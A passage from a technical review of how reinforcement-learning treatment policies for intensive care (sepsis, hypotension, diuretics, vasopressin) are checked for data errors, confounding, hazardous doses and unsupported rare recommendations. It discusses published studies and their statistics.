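In the second transition, a patient's consciousness and blood pressure suddenly worsened, but the record showed no treatment until the next step. The doctor attributed the delay to a wrongly recorded time. After the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, this transition was no longer flagged either.

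The paper does not report the policy's estimated value before or after these corrections. The 29% is the effect of deleting the first transition, and changing its blood pressure to 80 may have had a different effect. The two transitions were no longer flagged, which means only that the influence of each fell to 5% or less.

The review shows that a doctor can find plausible data errors by looking at very few records. It doesn't give a success rate, because the paper presents the other four flagged transitions, two of them from the same stay, without reporting the doctor's judgement of them. The doctor also worked with the team and helped choose the measure of patient similarity, which affects which records the method flags. With a wider definition of "similar", each record has more neighbours and less influence, so an evaluation can pass the test simply because it averages over patients who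 have less in common. The paper reports results for only one definition.

Correcting only the flagged records can also leave the same kind of error elsewhere. If treatment times in the database are often one step late, many of the other 6,857 transitions, which nobody reviewed, probably have the same fault. Reviewing a random sample of them would show how common it is. In *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026) select some of a homelessness charity's case notes for expert labelling, with known probabilities. They can then use the expert labels to correct for errors in the machine-made labels on the rest as well.

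### Biases that many records share

Influence analysis finds estimates that depend on a few records. It can't find an error that affects most of them. If an error adds the same amount b to every patient's return, it adds b to the estimate whether or not record j is included, and the influence stays the same:

(v̂₋ⱼ + b) − (v̂ + b) = v̂₋ⱼ − v̂

Confounding works in a similar way. In the first section's example of a useful treatment that looked harmful, 164 of the 500 treated patients died. Deleting the record of one of those deaths changes the treated group's mortality from 32.8% to 32.7%. No record comes near the 5% threshold, even though the conclusion that the treatment is harmful is false.

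*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) gives a real example of an apparent gain that probably came from a shared bias. The study used a registry of stroke patients from 20 large South Korean hospitals to learn a policy for choosing among six anti-clotting drug strategies. The outcome was disability three months after the stroke, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The study compared the policy with the doctors' choices using fitted Q-evaluation with a neural network.

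The researcher then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the outcome. The difference is how much better or worse the patient did than expected. The table shows the policy's estimated gain over the doctors before and after this adjustment. One point on the disability scale corresponds to 0.167.

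| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Disability at three months, adjusted | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 |
| Disability and early deterioration, both adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
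| Disability at one year, adjusted | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

A patient's condition on arrival is the same whichever policy chooses the treatment, so if the evaluation were accurate, subtracting a prediction based on that condition should lower the value of both policies equally and leave the gain unchanged. Since the gain shrank, the network's estimates had probably counted differences in how sick patients were as an effect of treatment.

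The three-month comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the adjustment, because the adjusted reward also leaves out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. At one year, the final rewards differ only in the adjustment, and the gain disappears. The study estimates that the adjustment may also remove up to 27% of any real benefit. Correcting for that would raise the estimate of +0.0033 to about +0.0045, or less than 3% of a point on the disability scale. The intervals don't exclude a small real gain, but even the largest unadjusted gain was only 8% of a point.

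The study did not calculate influences, but another of its checks suggests why they would not have exposed the problem. It compared patients who went home with a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with the 4,403 who did not. The adjustment reduced the apparent benefit of statins from 0.0355 to 0.0088. In a plain comparison of group averages, deleting one of the 4,403 patients could change the result by at most 0.0002, less than a hundredth of that reduction. The data might also contain influential records, but correcting them would not remove this bias.

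The E-value, a check designed for confounding, also missed the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For the gain of +0.0101 it was about 18, which would normally count as very robust. But the suspected source of bias was severity, which the hospitals had recorded. The study also calculated the E-value from the gain divided by its standard error, so a more precise estimate gets a higher E-value even if it is just as biased.

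A test of the whole cohort is better suited to this kind of bias, but it is hard to carry out for long stays. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) tried one on the usual sepsis data in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*. If a model of clinicians' choices is right and no confounder is missing, weights based on it should make groups with different treatments similar in their characteristics. After weighting, the groups were still too different by the usual standard. With 25 possible actions at each step, few patients share the same sequence of treatments, and the weights soon became extremely variable. Capping the weights seemed to help, but at later steps it gave nearly every patient the same weight, which is equivalent to not weighting. Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies are at high risk of bias or the available tests are inadequate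 for them.

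## Checking recommendations against rules for hazardous doses

A system can also flag a recommendation because it conflicts with medical knowledge, regardless of how often clinicians took that action. Untreated, very low blood pressure can damage organs, so a doctor would object to a policy that ignored it even if many patients in the records went untreated. Safety engineers at the University of York worked with hospital doctors on two sets of rules based on this kind of knowledge for sepsis policies.

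### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so patients react quickly to a change in dose. A sharp increase can cause very high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a sharp decrease can make blood pressure collapse. Clinicians therefore change the dose gradually. A policy that picks the best treatment for each state separately has nothing built in to keep dose changes gradual.

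Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, counted how often a learned treatment policy makes large jumps in vasopressor dose. They trained a neural network on MIMIC-III sepsis patients and tested it on 2,160 others. The policy has five vasopressor levels, each represented by its median dose: 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 or 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors usually consider anything above 0.5 high. The researchers defined a major change as a jump from zero to the top level, or back, in one time step.

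The learned policy's recommendations included at least one major change for 756 patients, about 13 times as many as the 57 under the clinicians' treatment. The policy recommended vasopressors only about 2.5 times as often as clinicians gave them, so more frequent use alone probably doesn't explain the additional major changes.

The researchers then made two changes. They added the change in vasopressor dose since the previous step to the state, and they added a penalty to the loss, the quantity that the network minimises during training:

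λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

V is the recommended dose minus the dose in the previous step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| | Clinicians | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a major change | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The number of patients with a major change fell by 77.5%, but the policy also lost about three-quarters of its estimated advantage over clinicians. These major changes may have accounted for much of the apparent benefit, or the modifications may have altered many other recommendations too. The estimates come from a model fitted to patient records, so they may be too optimistic for both policies.

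Jia and colleagues don't report testing the two modifications separately, and the penalty as published may have done very little. A network learns through small adjustments that lower the loss. The recommended dose can take only five values, and a small adjustment almost never changes which one the network scores highest, so the penalty almost always stays the same. Unless the code differs from the published formula, the penalty therefore can't guide the training, and the improvement would have come from the new state variable or from chance differences between training runs.

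Raising the vasopressor dose from the lowest non-zero level, 0.04, to the highest is a jump of 0.746, just under the 0.75 threshold. A policy could therefore go from no vasopressor to the highest dose in two steps without any penalty.

A jump in the recorded dose may also have been gradual. The data preparation follows the AI Clinician's, which divides records into four-hour steps, so a nurse could raise the dose in small increments over one step and the record would still show a single jump. Checking for sudden changes requires the original infusion times.

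*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team would identify a hazard like this one. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine learning engineers went through a list of ways treatment can deviate from what doctors intend, such as omission, delay or error. They identified six hazards for vasopressors: giving none, giving one unnecessarily, giving the wrong drug, giving the wrong dose, changing the dose suddenly and giving the drug late. They left out early use because research on it was still under way.

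The paper examines only the sudden change in detail. It requires the policy's sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" but sets no numerical limit. It accepts the modified policy as meeting this requirement, although three times as many patients had a major change under that policy as under clinicians.

The dose-change check would not have flagged the recommendation for Ji and colleagues' heart-surgery patient, because restarting her vasopressor at 0.13 is a small change by this measure. Her case would come under giving a vasopressor unnecessarily, which is on the team's list but is much harder to turn into a rule.

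### Four unsafe scenarios for the AI Clinician

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) tested the AI Clinician against a broader set of rules. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), the work began when Jia noticed that no hard-coded rule stopped the system from making obviously dangerous decisions. Clinicians on the team, including two of the AI Clinician's developers, then used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four scenarios. These cover extreme underdosing and overdosing of fluids and vasopressors, as far as the recorded data allowed.

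Two of them use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid. All pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe treatment | Decisions for such patients | Unsafe decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
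| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose (above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| D | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose (above 240 mL per hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

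The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, and the difference in scenario C was not statistically significant. Because there is no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs and found the same pattern.

Scenario C had only 661 decisions, so their test could detect differences larger than about 5 percentage points but not smaller ones, compared with a threshold of 0.13 points in scenario B. The test also treats all decisions as independent, although many must come from the same patients, so the significant differences are less certain than they look.

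The paper plots the policy's rate in each scenario and gives only the total as a number. Out of 984,269 decisions, the AI Clinician made 20,079 unsafe ones and clinicians made 21,489. (The clinicians' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more. Some decisions may belong to two scenarios, or one of the figures may be a misprint.)

These totals imply a minimum rate for scenario A. If the policy made no more unsafe decisions than clinicians did in B, C and D, those scenarios account for at most 6,859 of its 20,079 unsafe decisions, leaving at least 13,220 in A. So the AI Clinician recommended little or no treatment for at least 45% of these very low blood pressures, compared with 54% for clinicians. It did better than clinicians, but still often made a choice that the team itself had defined as unsafe.

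### Reasons that the records leave out

Intensive-care doctors are unlikely to have neglected more than half of their patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients went untreated in scenario A. The untreated patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, and were less often sedated. Their doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure because the patients were otherwise fairly well.

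Some of the others were probably dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, since the exclusion rules don't catch every such patient. A few of the low pressures may have been measurement errors or brief drops, like the untreated low pressure that a doctor reviewed for Gottesman and colleagues. In scenario B, doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for example to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries after a brain haemorrhage.

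Some unsafe decisions have no good justification. In scenario D, doctors were more likely to give large amounts of fluid to patients producing little urine. Festor and colleagues describe this as a common decision that may be harmful and may not help the kidneys. A rule based on medical knowledge can identify habits like this, whereas a policy that imitates clinicians would copy them.

Without the doctors' reasons for their decisions, it is hard to say whether the policy is safer than they are. If a doctor leaves a dying patient's low blood pressure untreated and the policy recommends a vasopressor, the rules count only the doctor's decision as unsafe. The policy is also scored on patients whose condition resulted from the doctors' earlier treatment, such as those in scenario D, who have already accumulated more than 10 litres of fluid. A policy that gives less fluid might have kept these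 patients out of that scenario, but it might also have caused problems that none of the four rules cover.

### Hazardous treatments can be common

A rarity flag would miss most of scenario A. Clinicians gave little or no treatment in 54% of these decisions, so a policy that recommends the same is following common practice.

The four scenarios do not flag the recommendation that Ji and colleagues found with their rarity rule. For the heart-surgery patient, the policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid over four hours, or 212 millilitres per hour, which is below the limit of 240. The vasopressor dose of 0.13 was a fifth of the limit. None of the scenarios restricts vasopressors when the mean arterial pressure is between 55 and 95, so a policy could give moderate doses to every stable patient in that range without any of them being counted as unsafe. The AI Clinician can therefore make fewer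 hazardous decisions than clinicians and still recommend vasopressors in many states where clinicians almost never gave them.

A rare treatment can also be reasonable. Suppose the patients in one state all have low blood pressure, and clinicians give nearly all of them some combination of fluid and vasopressor. One moderate combination might make up only 1% of the decisions because clinicians choose the others slightly more often. A rarity rule would flag it, although it may be as safe as the rest.

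More rules would cover more hazards, but someone has to think of them, and the data must contain the facts they depend on. Festor and colleagues mention several hazards they did not include, such as giving fluid rapidly to a patient with pulmonary oedema. A broad enough rule against this could have flagged the recommendation for the heart-surgery patient, but the signs of her oedema were in clinical notes that the model did not use.

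### Retraining with a safety penalty

Festor and colleagues next retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for every recorded decision that matched one of the four scenarios. They used trial and error to find a penalty large enough to change the policy. On the original ±100 scale, 30 points equals a difference of 15 percentage points in survival.

The retrained policy made 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than clinicians and 6% fewer than the original policy. By the same arithmetic as before, it must still have recommended little or no treatment for at least 41% of the very low blood pressures in scenario A.

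The improvement may be so small partly because the AI Clinician groups patient states into clusters. The penalty applies only to records that meet a scenario's conditions, but the policy has to give the same recommendation to everyone in a cluster. If 10% of the lightly treated patients in a cluster had a pressure below 55, the average penalty for light treatment there would be 3 points, equivalent to 1.5 percentage points of survival. The policy could easily still recommend light treatment for the whole cluster, including patients with a pressure below 55. A hard-coded rule that checks the patient's actual blood pressure before the system displays a recommendation would block light treatment for all of those patients, but it would also override doctors who have good reasons to tolerate a low pressure. Sending the recommendation to a clinician for review avoids that problem.

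The penalty may not explain all of the improvement either, because the researchers also changed the learning method. They retrained the policy with Q-learning, which learns directly from recorded transitions, whereas the original algorithm used estimated transition probabilities.

Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalty improved safety without substantially reducing performance. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, partly because the penalties count against it. The clinicians' estimated value was 0. If the scale is still ±100, 99.5 means that almost no patients die and 0 means that about half do, but mortality in the AI Clinician's data was about 22%. Estimates this far from the recorded outcomes are weak evidence that the retrained policy would treat patients as well as the original.

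A penalty also doesn't fix the model's other problems, such as the artificial endings that Ji and colleagues found, missing diagnoses, or a cell that contains only six patients. Once a policy has been trained on a rule, a lower count of violations shows that the training worked, but it is no longer an independent test of safety.

Retraining could even lead the policy to recommend vasopressors for stable patients more often. The retrained policy recommended low-dose vasopressors more often, possibly to correct untreated low blood pressure. If it recommends them for whole clusters, some stable patients will be included, and none of the four scenarios would count this as unsafe. Repeating Ji and colleagues' count of rare vasopressor recommendations with the retrained policy would show whether this happened.

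## Limiting recommendations to choices clinicians already make

All the checks described so far come after researchers have computed a policy. Researchers can instead restrict the computation so that the policy can't recommend a treatment that clinicians seldom gave to similar patients. The AI Clinician's minimum of five observations was a weak limit of this kind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) set a much stricter one in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, where the policy chooses a treatment only if clinicians disagreed about what to do.

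### Where similar patients received different treatments

The study covers 15,653 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III with at least three mean arterial pressure readings below 65. It divides each stay into one-hour steps, for up to 72 hours, and sorts treatment into four categories: none, fluids only, vasopressors only, or both. It ignores doses. The researchers built the policy as follows:

1. They trained a model to predict which treatment clinicians gave, which produces a weight wᵢ for each patient variable. The similarity of two records x and x′ is exp(−Σ wᵢ²(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²). It is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones.
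2. They called two records neighbours if their similarity was at least 0.95. A treatment was allowed for a patient only if at least 20 neighbours had received it. A record with more than one allowed treatment is a decision point.
3. They grouped the decision points into decision regions. They split a group further if patients who received different treatments differed by more than one standard deviation on any variable, or if too many patients left the group and soon came back.
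4. They dropped all other time steps, merged consecutive hours in the same region into one decision, and computed the best treatment for each region.

Outside the regions, the policy follows usual practice. The training data contained 102,844 time points with a pressure below 65, and the method reduced them to 19 regions. A doctor can read 19 recommendations in one sitting, but not the AI Clinician's 750.

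The researchers learned three policies, each with a different goal, and scored them on held-out patients with weighted importance sampling. Higher values are better.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Raise blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Lower the risk of death at each step | −0.48 | 785 |
| Survive 30 days | −0.30 | 705 |

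Earlier hypotension policies learned from the same database had effective sample sizes of a few hundred or less. The improvement comes mostly from evaluating a policy that differs from usual care at fewer decisions. If 42% of patients faced one decision on which clinicians were evenly split, and the policy agreed with usual care for everyone else, the effective sample size would be about 704 out of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues also capped the largest 5% of weights, which raises the effective sample size.

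The estimate for each region can be imprecise even when the effective sample size is high. About 11% of patients in the cohort died, and with 20 patients, the standard error of a death rate near 11% is 7 percentage points, so one of two equally good treatments can look better by chance. But the policy chooses from at most four treatments, so it is less likely to pick one that only looks good by chance than a policy that chooses from 25.

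The reason the clinicians disagreed is harder to determine. The similarity measure already accounts for the recorded variables that best predict treatment, so the remaining disagreement could reflect habit or something the doctors saw that the database lacks. If some doctors simply prefer fluids and others prefer vasopressors, a decision region is close to a natural experiment. But if they were responding to unrecorded information, the method has selected the situations where confounding is worst. Splitting groups whose patients differ by more than a standard deviation protects only against large differences in recorded variables.

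### Common treatments can still be surprising

Overall, the learned policies were slightly more conservative than clinicians. Vasopressors, with or without fluids, were the clinicians' most common choice in 10 of the 19 regions, but the policies favoured them in only 7 or 8. In region 2, patients had borderline low blood pressure and otherwise reassuring measurements. Clinicians tended to give them vasopressors, while two of the three policies recommended no treatment. That recommendation is plausible, because the clinicians may have been reacting to the blood pressure reading alone.

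In regions 6 and 7, the policy recommended both fluids and vasopressors, which was more aggressive than usual care. Patients in region 6 had already received large amounts of both and needed a lot of oxygen, and those in region 7 had already received high vasopressor doses. Clinicians may have held back fluids in region 6 because more fluid could build up in the patients' lungs, the same risk that made the recommendation for the heart-surgery patient look wrong. The model's variables included past doses, but the policy gave them less weight than the clinicians apparently did.

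Regions 17 and 18 contain the patients with the lowest blood pressure. Clinicians were split over how to treat them, and two of the three policies recommended no treatment at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients tended to do badly whatever treatment they received, so the algorithm estimated little benefit from treating them.

The scoring may have contributed too, at least for the policy that aims to raise blood pressure. It gives −1 for death, 0 for survival and a penalty between −1 and 0 for each further region the patient enters. With the study's discount factor of 0.98, a patient who passes through two more regions at −0.6 each and then survives scores −1.19, which is worse than the −1 for a patient who dies immediately. The algorithm can therefore rank a quick death above a long recovery with low blood pressure. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

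A rarity flag would have missed all of these recommendations, because enough similar patients had received each treatment. Reading the records didn't show whether the recommendations were sound either. The researchers reviewed the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had disagreed with the policy and found general plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" but no reasons for particular treatments. Notes can reveal a diagnosis that the model lacks, as they did for the man with lung cancer, but they seldom explain why a doctor chose fluids at a particular time.

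The four broad categories also don't separate unusual doses from ordinary ones. In this study, both the recommendation for the heart-surgery patient and a low-dose vasopressor infusion with a little fluid would count as "fluids and vasopressors". Merging hours adds to the problem, because a patient who received fluids and then a vasopressor some hours later in the same region also falls into this category.

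### Filtering out rare actions

A simpler limit works with any set of discrete actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning first estimates G(a | s), the probability that clinicians take action a in state s. It then keeps an action only if

G(a | s) ≥ τ × max G(a′ | s)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The policy takes the action with the highest estimated value among those that remain. As *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains, a threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning and a threshold of 1 gives a policy that only imitates.

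In the state that Ji and colleagues inspected, clinicians took the recommended action 6 times and the most common one 161 times. The ratio is

6 / 161 ≈ 0.037

so any threshold above 0.037 removes the recommendation. With τ = 0.1, the action would have needed 17 uses to survive. For the hundred rarest recommendations in the same study, the average counts of 6.4 and 154.5 give a ratio of 0.041. A threshold of 0.1 would probably have removed most of them.

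The algorithm also applies the filter when it computes the values of later states, so an inflated estimate for a rare action can't raise the values of earlier states, as it could in the AI Clinician.

But in states with little data, the filter has the same weakness as a share threshold. If clinicians took the most common action 20 times and another action 5 times, the second action has a ratio of 0.25 and easily passes. The hypotension study's requirement of 20 neighbours would remove it. Filtering also doesn't stop the algorithm from choosing a remaining action that looks best only by chance, and the actions just above the threshold have the noisiest estimates.

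Other methods discourage unfamiliar actions without forbidding them. Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the training objective that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. Implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating such actions during training. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* combines implicit Q-learning with a penalty that grows with the average distance between a recorded state-action pair and its ten nearest neighbours in the data.

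This kind of pessimism does not necessarily bring a policy closer to usual practice. On the sepsis data, adding the distance penalty lowered agreement with clinicians from 68.7% to 64.2% and increased the average difference in vasopressor dose. The penalties apply to recorded decisions, so they make clinicians' unusual choices look worse, but they don't limit how often the policy disagrees with clinicians. A hospital that wants such a limit has to impose it separately.

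### Leaving most decisions to clinicians

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes PROP-RL, a method that limits a policy's recommendations to choices clinicians already make. The study covered 36,570 hospital admissions in Michigan in which the patient needed extra oxygen on the first day. Each day, the policy recommends whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid through the kidneys.

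PROP-RL combines a batch-constrained filter with a penalty on poorly known parts of the data. After training, it also makes the policy defer to the clinician in any state where, according to the model, neither choice would affect the outcome much. The researchers chose the threshold for this effect, the number of states, and other settings by comparing results across ten splits of the training data.

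The final policy has 60 states. It defers in 36, recommends the clinicians' majority choice in 22 and departs from it in only 2. In those two states it always recommends a diuretic, which clinicians gave 34% and 35% of the time. In the test year, the policy changed 3,858 of 53,591 daily decisions, or about 7%.

| Test patients | Deaths under usual care | Estimated deaths under the policy | Reduction, percentage points (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
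|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,805 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.5 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 3,168 |
| The 2,152 who passed through the two states | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 2.75) | 550 |

Multiplying each reduction by the number of patients gives about 35 fewer deaths in the whole group and 34 in the smaller one. Nearly all of the estimated benefit is therefore in patients who passed through those two states, so a clinician can focus on them. The evidence is still limited, because an effective sample of 550 with a mortality of 2.2% corresponds to only about 12 deaths.

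Patients in the two states were older than average and had mild kidney impairment, which could explain why doctors hesitated to give a diuretic. Lee, Tang and colleagues argue that these patients may still benefit, because high levels of BNP, a hormone released by a strained heart, suggest that they have too much fluid. That fits one state, where the average BNP was 540, compared with 397 in the whole population, but in the other state the average was only 406.

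Deferring was essential for evaluating the policy. Without it, even with the filter and the penalty in place, no candidate reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data. With a yes-or-no decision every day, small disagreements accumulate quickly. If clinicians make the recommended choice 70% of the time, only 0.7⁸, or about 6%, of eight-day stays match the policy throughout. When the policy defers, its action probabilities equal the clinicians', so the patient's weight doesn't change.

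Deferring to clinicians doesn't guarantee a good policy. When the researchers kept deferral but used only one split of the data and one definition of the states, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than under usual care. The model can also be wrong about which states are unimportant. If doctors give diuretics mainly to sicker patients, confounding can hide a real benefit, and the policy will then defer in states where advice would help.

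Even the 22 majority recommendations need some review. They are ordinary treatments, but the policy also recommends them for patients whose doctors chose something else, perhaps sometimes for a good reason.

### Choosing among clinician-like proposals

Pei and colleagues, whose language-model sepsis policy had an effective sample size of 1.9, limit recommendations by sampling from a model trained to imitate clinicians. The model assigns a probability to each of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. At each step, the method draws eight proposals from these probabilities. It discards proposals on which two value estimates disagree too much, unless that would leave none, and recommends the remaining proposal with the highest estimated value.

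The policy's probability for each treatment has an exact formula. Rank all 25 treatments by the selection rule. Let F(a) be the total probability of treatment a and everything ranked below it, and F⁻(a) the same total without a. With N proposals,

π(a) = F(a)ᴺ − F⁻(a)ᴺ

because a wins when all the proposals rank at or below it and at least one of them is a. For the top-ranked treatment, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. No treatment can become more than N times as likely as it was under the imitation model.

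The next table shows the result of applying each limit to the rare action in the inspected sepsis state, assuming that the action has the highest estimated value and that the imitation model exactly matches how often clinicians chose it.

| Rule | How often the policy recommends the rare action |
|---|---|
| No restriction | Always |
| Filter with τ = 0.05 | Never |
| At least 20 similar patients | Never |
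| Best of 4 proposals | 3.7% |
| Best of 8 proposals | 7.4% |
| Clinicians, for comparison | 0.95% |

Best-of-8 sampling recommends the unsupported treatment much less often than an unrestricted policy would, but nearly eight times as often as it was used in practice. A patient who spent ten steps in such a state would have a 53% chance of being recommended that treatment at least once. The published method also sharpens the probabilities before sampling, which should make rare treatments somewhat rarer. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that drawing from clinician-like proposals doesn't guarantee that the data contain enough comparable patients.

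On 500 held-out patients, their main estimate of the policy's value was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for clinicians, on a scale from −1 (death) to +1 (survival). The difference was 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. At a second hospital, in Beijing, the difference was 0.058, and the interval included zero.

The first result is hard to believe as a measure of survival. Stays in the test data had about ten steps, so a policy under which nobody died would score about 0.92 after discounting. A value of 0.881 implies a mortality of about 2%, but 15% of these patients died. A second estimator, which doesn't use importance weights, gave a smaller gain, equivalent to a reduction in mortality of about 6 percentage points.

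With that second estimator, the restricted policy had an estimated value of 0.685, compared with 0.684 for an unrestricted policy that always chooses the treatment with the highest estimated value. The limit therefore did not lower the estimated value, but the estimate for the unrestricted policy depends heavily on treatments with little data, so a real advantage could easily go undetected.

The limit also does not guarantee that every recommendation is sensible. In a hypothetical review by a doctor, the policy continues the highest level of fluid for a patient who has stable blood pressure and normal lactate and has already received a large amount of fluid. The doctor reduces it to the lowest non-zero level.

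### What the limits can exclude

Every limit on rare actions can rule out the best treatment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if clinicians never use the best treatment in some state, batch-constrained Q-learning can't discover it, no matter how much data there is.

Limiting recommendations can also exclude good treatments that clinicians use, but seldom. Suppose they give a treatment to 45 of 5,000 patients in a state, and it cuts mortality from 8% to 4%. With 45 patients, the standard error is about 3 points, so ignoring the result is reasonable. With ten times as much data, there are 450 treated patients and the standard error is about 1 point, which is enough to detect the benefit. A filter based on a ratio would still exclude the treatment, because the proportions haven't changed. A minimum of 20 patients would admit it in both cases, so the additional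 data could change the recommendation. Neither rule removes confounding.

A learned rule for vasopressin shows how much a strict limit might exclude. Doctors often add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, when norepinephrine alone doesn't raise a patient's blood pressure enough. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to learn a rule for when to start it, then tested the rule mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

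| At the start of vasopressin, in the other hospitals | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who receive it | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose, micrograms per kilogram per minute | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median organ-failure (SOFA) score | 9 | 7 |

The advice is clearly more aggressive than usual care, but it rests on far more than six patients. Clinicians started vasopressin in 3,186 of the 10,217 patients, and about 800 of those starts (a quarter) came at a norepinephrine dose of 0.17 or less. How unusual the rule looks also depends on the hospital. In the Californian system, doctors who used vasopressin typically started it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14, which is lower than the rule's median elsewhere, so the rule may partly apply one hospital system's habits to others.

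An hourly action filter could still have blocked vasopressin starts, because each patient starts the drug only once, making a start rare in almost any given hour. If patients contributed more than about 31 hourly decisions each, the 3,186 starts would be less than 1% of all decisions. For treatments that begin once and continue, it makes more sense to count the patients who ever started in similar circumstances than to measure the share of hours in which someone started.

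Advice can be wrong even when there is enough data. Patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that the data lacked important influences on both treatment and survival, such as whether patients received the right antibiotics. An unrecorded influence that made both treatment and the outcome 1.46 times as likely could explain the whole association.

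They also question the reward, which subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. Twenty such reductions offset a death. Trials have found that vasopressin lowers the need for drugs like norepinephrine, so the algorithm could learn to start vasopressin early even if doing so saved no lives.

The trial evidence that Murray and colleagues cite is weaker for mortality, with a relative risk of 0.95 and an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. They consider the benefit in the vasopressin study larger than expected, but the gap is smaller than it looks because the study's figure is an odds ratio. About 41% of the test patients died, and at that mortality an odds ratio of 0.81 is a relative risk of roughly 0.9, which lies inside the trials' interval. The trials also compared drugs, while the learned rule concerns timing. In one of them, VANISH, doctors started vasopressin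 at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, so the rule's typical dose is within the range doctors have already used in a trial.

A randomised trial can test the timing directly. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial that compares starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute with waiting until they reach 0.4. Both strategies are within usual practice, and doctors can depart from them for individual patients. The trial won't cover all the learned rule's recommendations, because a quarter of the rule's starts come at a norepinephrine dose of 0.08 or less, which is below the trial's lower threshold.

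## How well clinicians judge unusual actions and unsafe recommendations

Clinicians judge the selected cases whichever selection method is used, so a method's value depends on how many of those cases are worth their time and how reliable their judgments are. Ji and colleagues reviewed two patients, which is too few to measure either. Better figures exist for the reverse problem, where a computer flags unusual decisions by clinicians instead of unusual recommendations by a policy.

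### Alerts about unusual clinical decisions

In *Outlier-based detection of unusual patient-management actions*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2016) tested whether a decision that differs from how similar past patients were treated is often a mistake. They trained models on 16,500 intensive-care cases and applied them to 8,158 others. Eighteen intensive-care clinicians then judged 240 of the resulting alerts.

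The group had already described the method in detail. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, applied it to 4,486 heart-surgery patients. Each medication and each laboratory test has its own model. At 8 o'clock every morning, the software turns the patient's record so far into a list of features, such as the latest platelet count, its trend and the time since the last order of a drug. The model then estimates P(y | x), the probability that doctors take action y over the next day for a patient in state x. Not ordering something also counts as an action. The anomaly score is

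Anom(x, y) = 1 − P(y | x)

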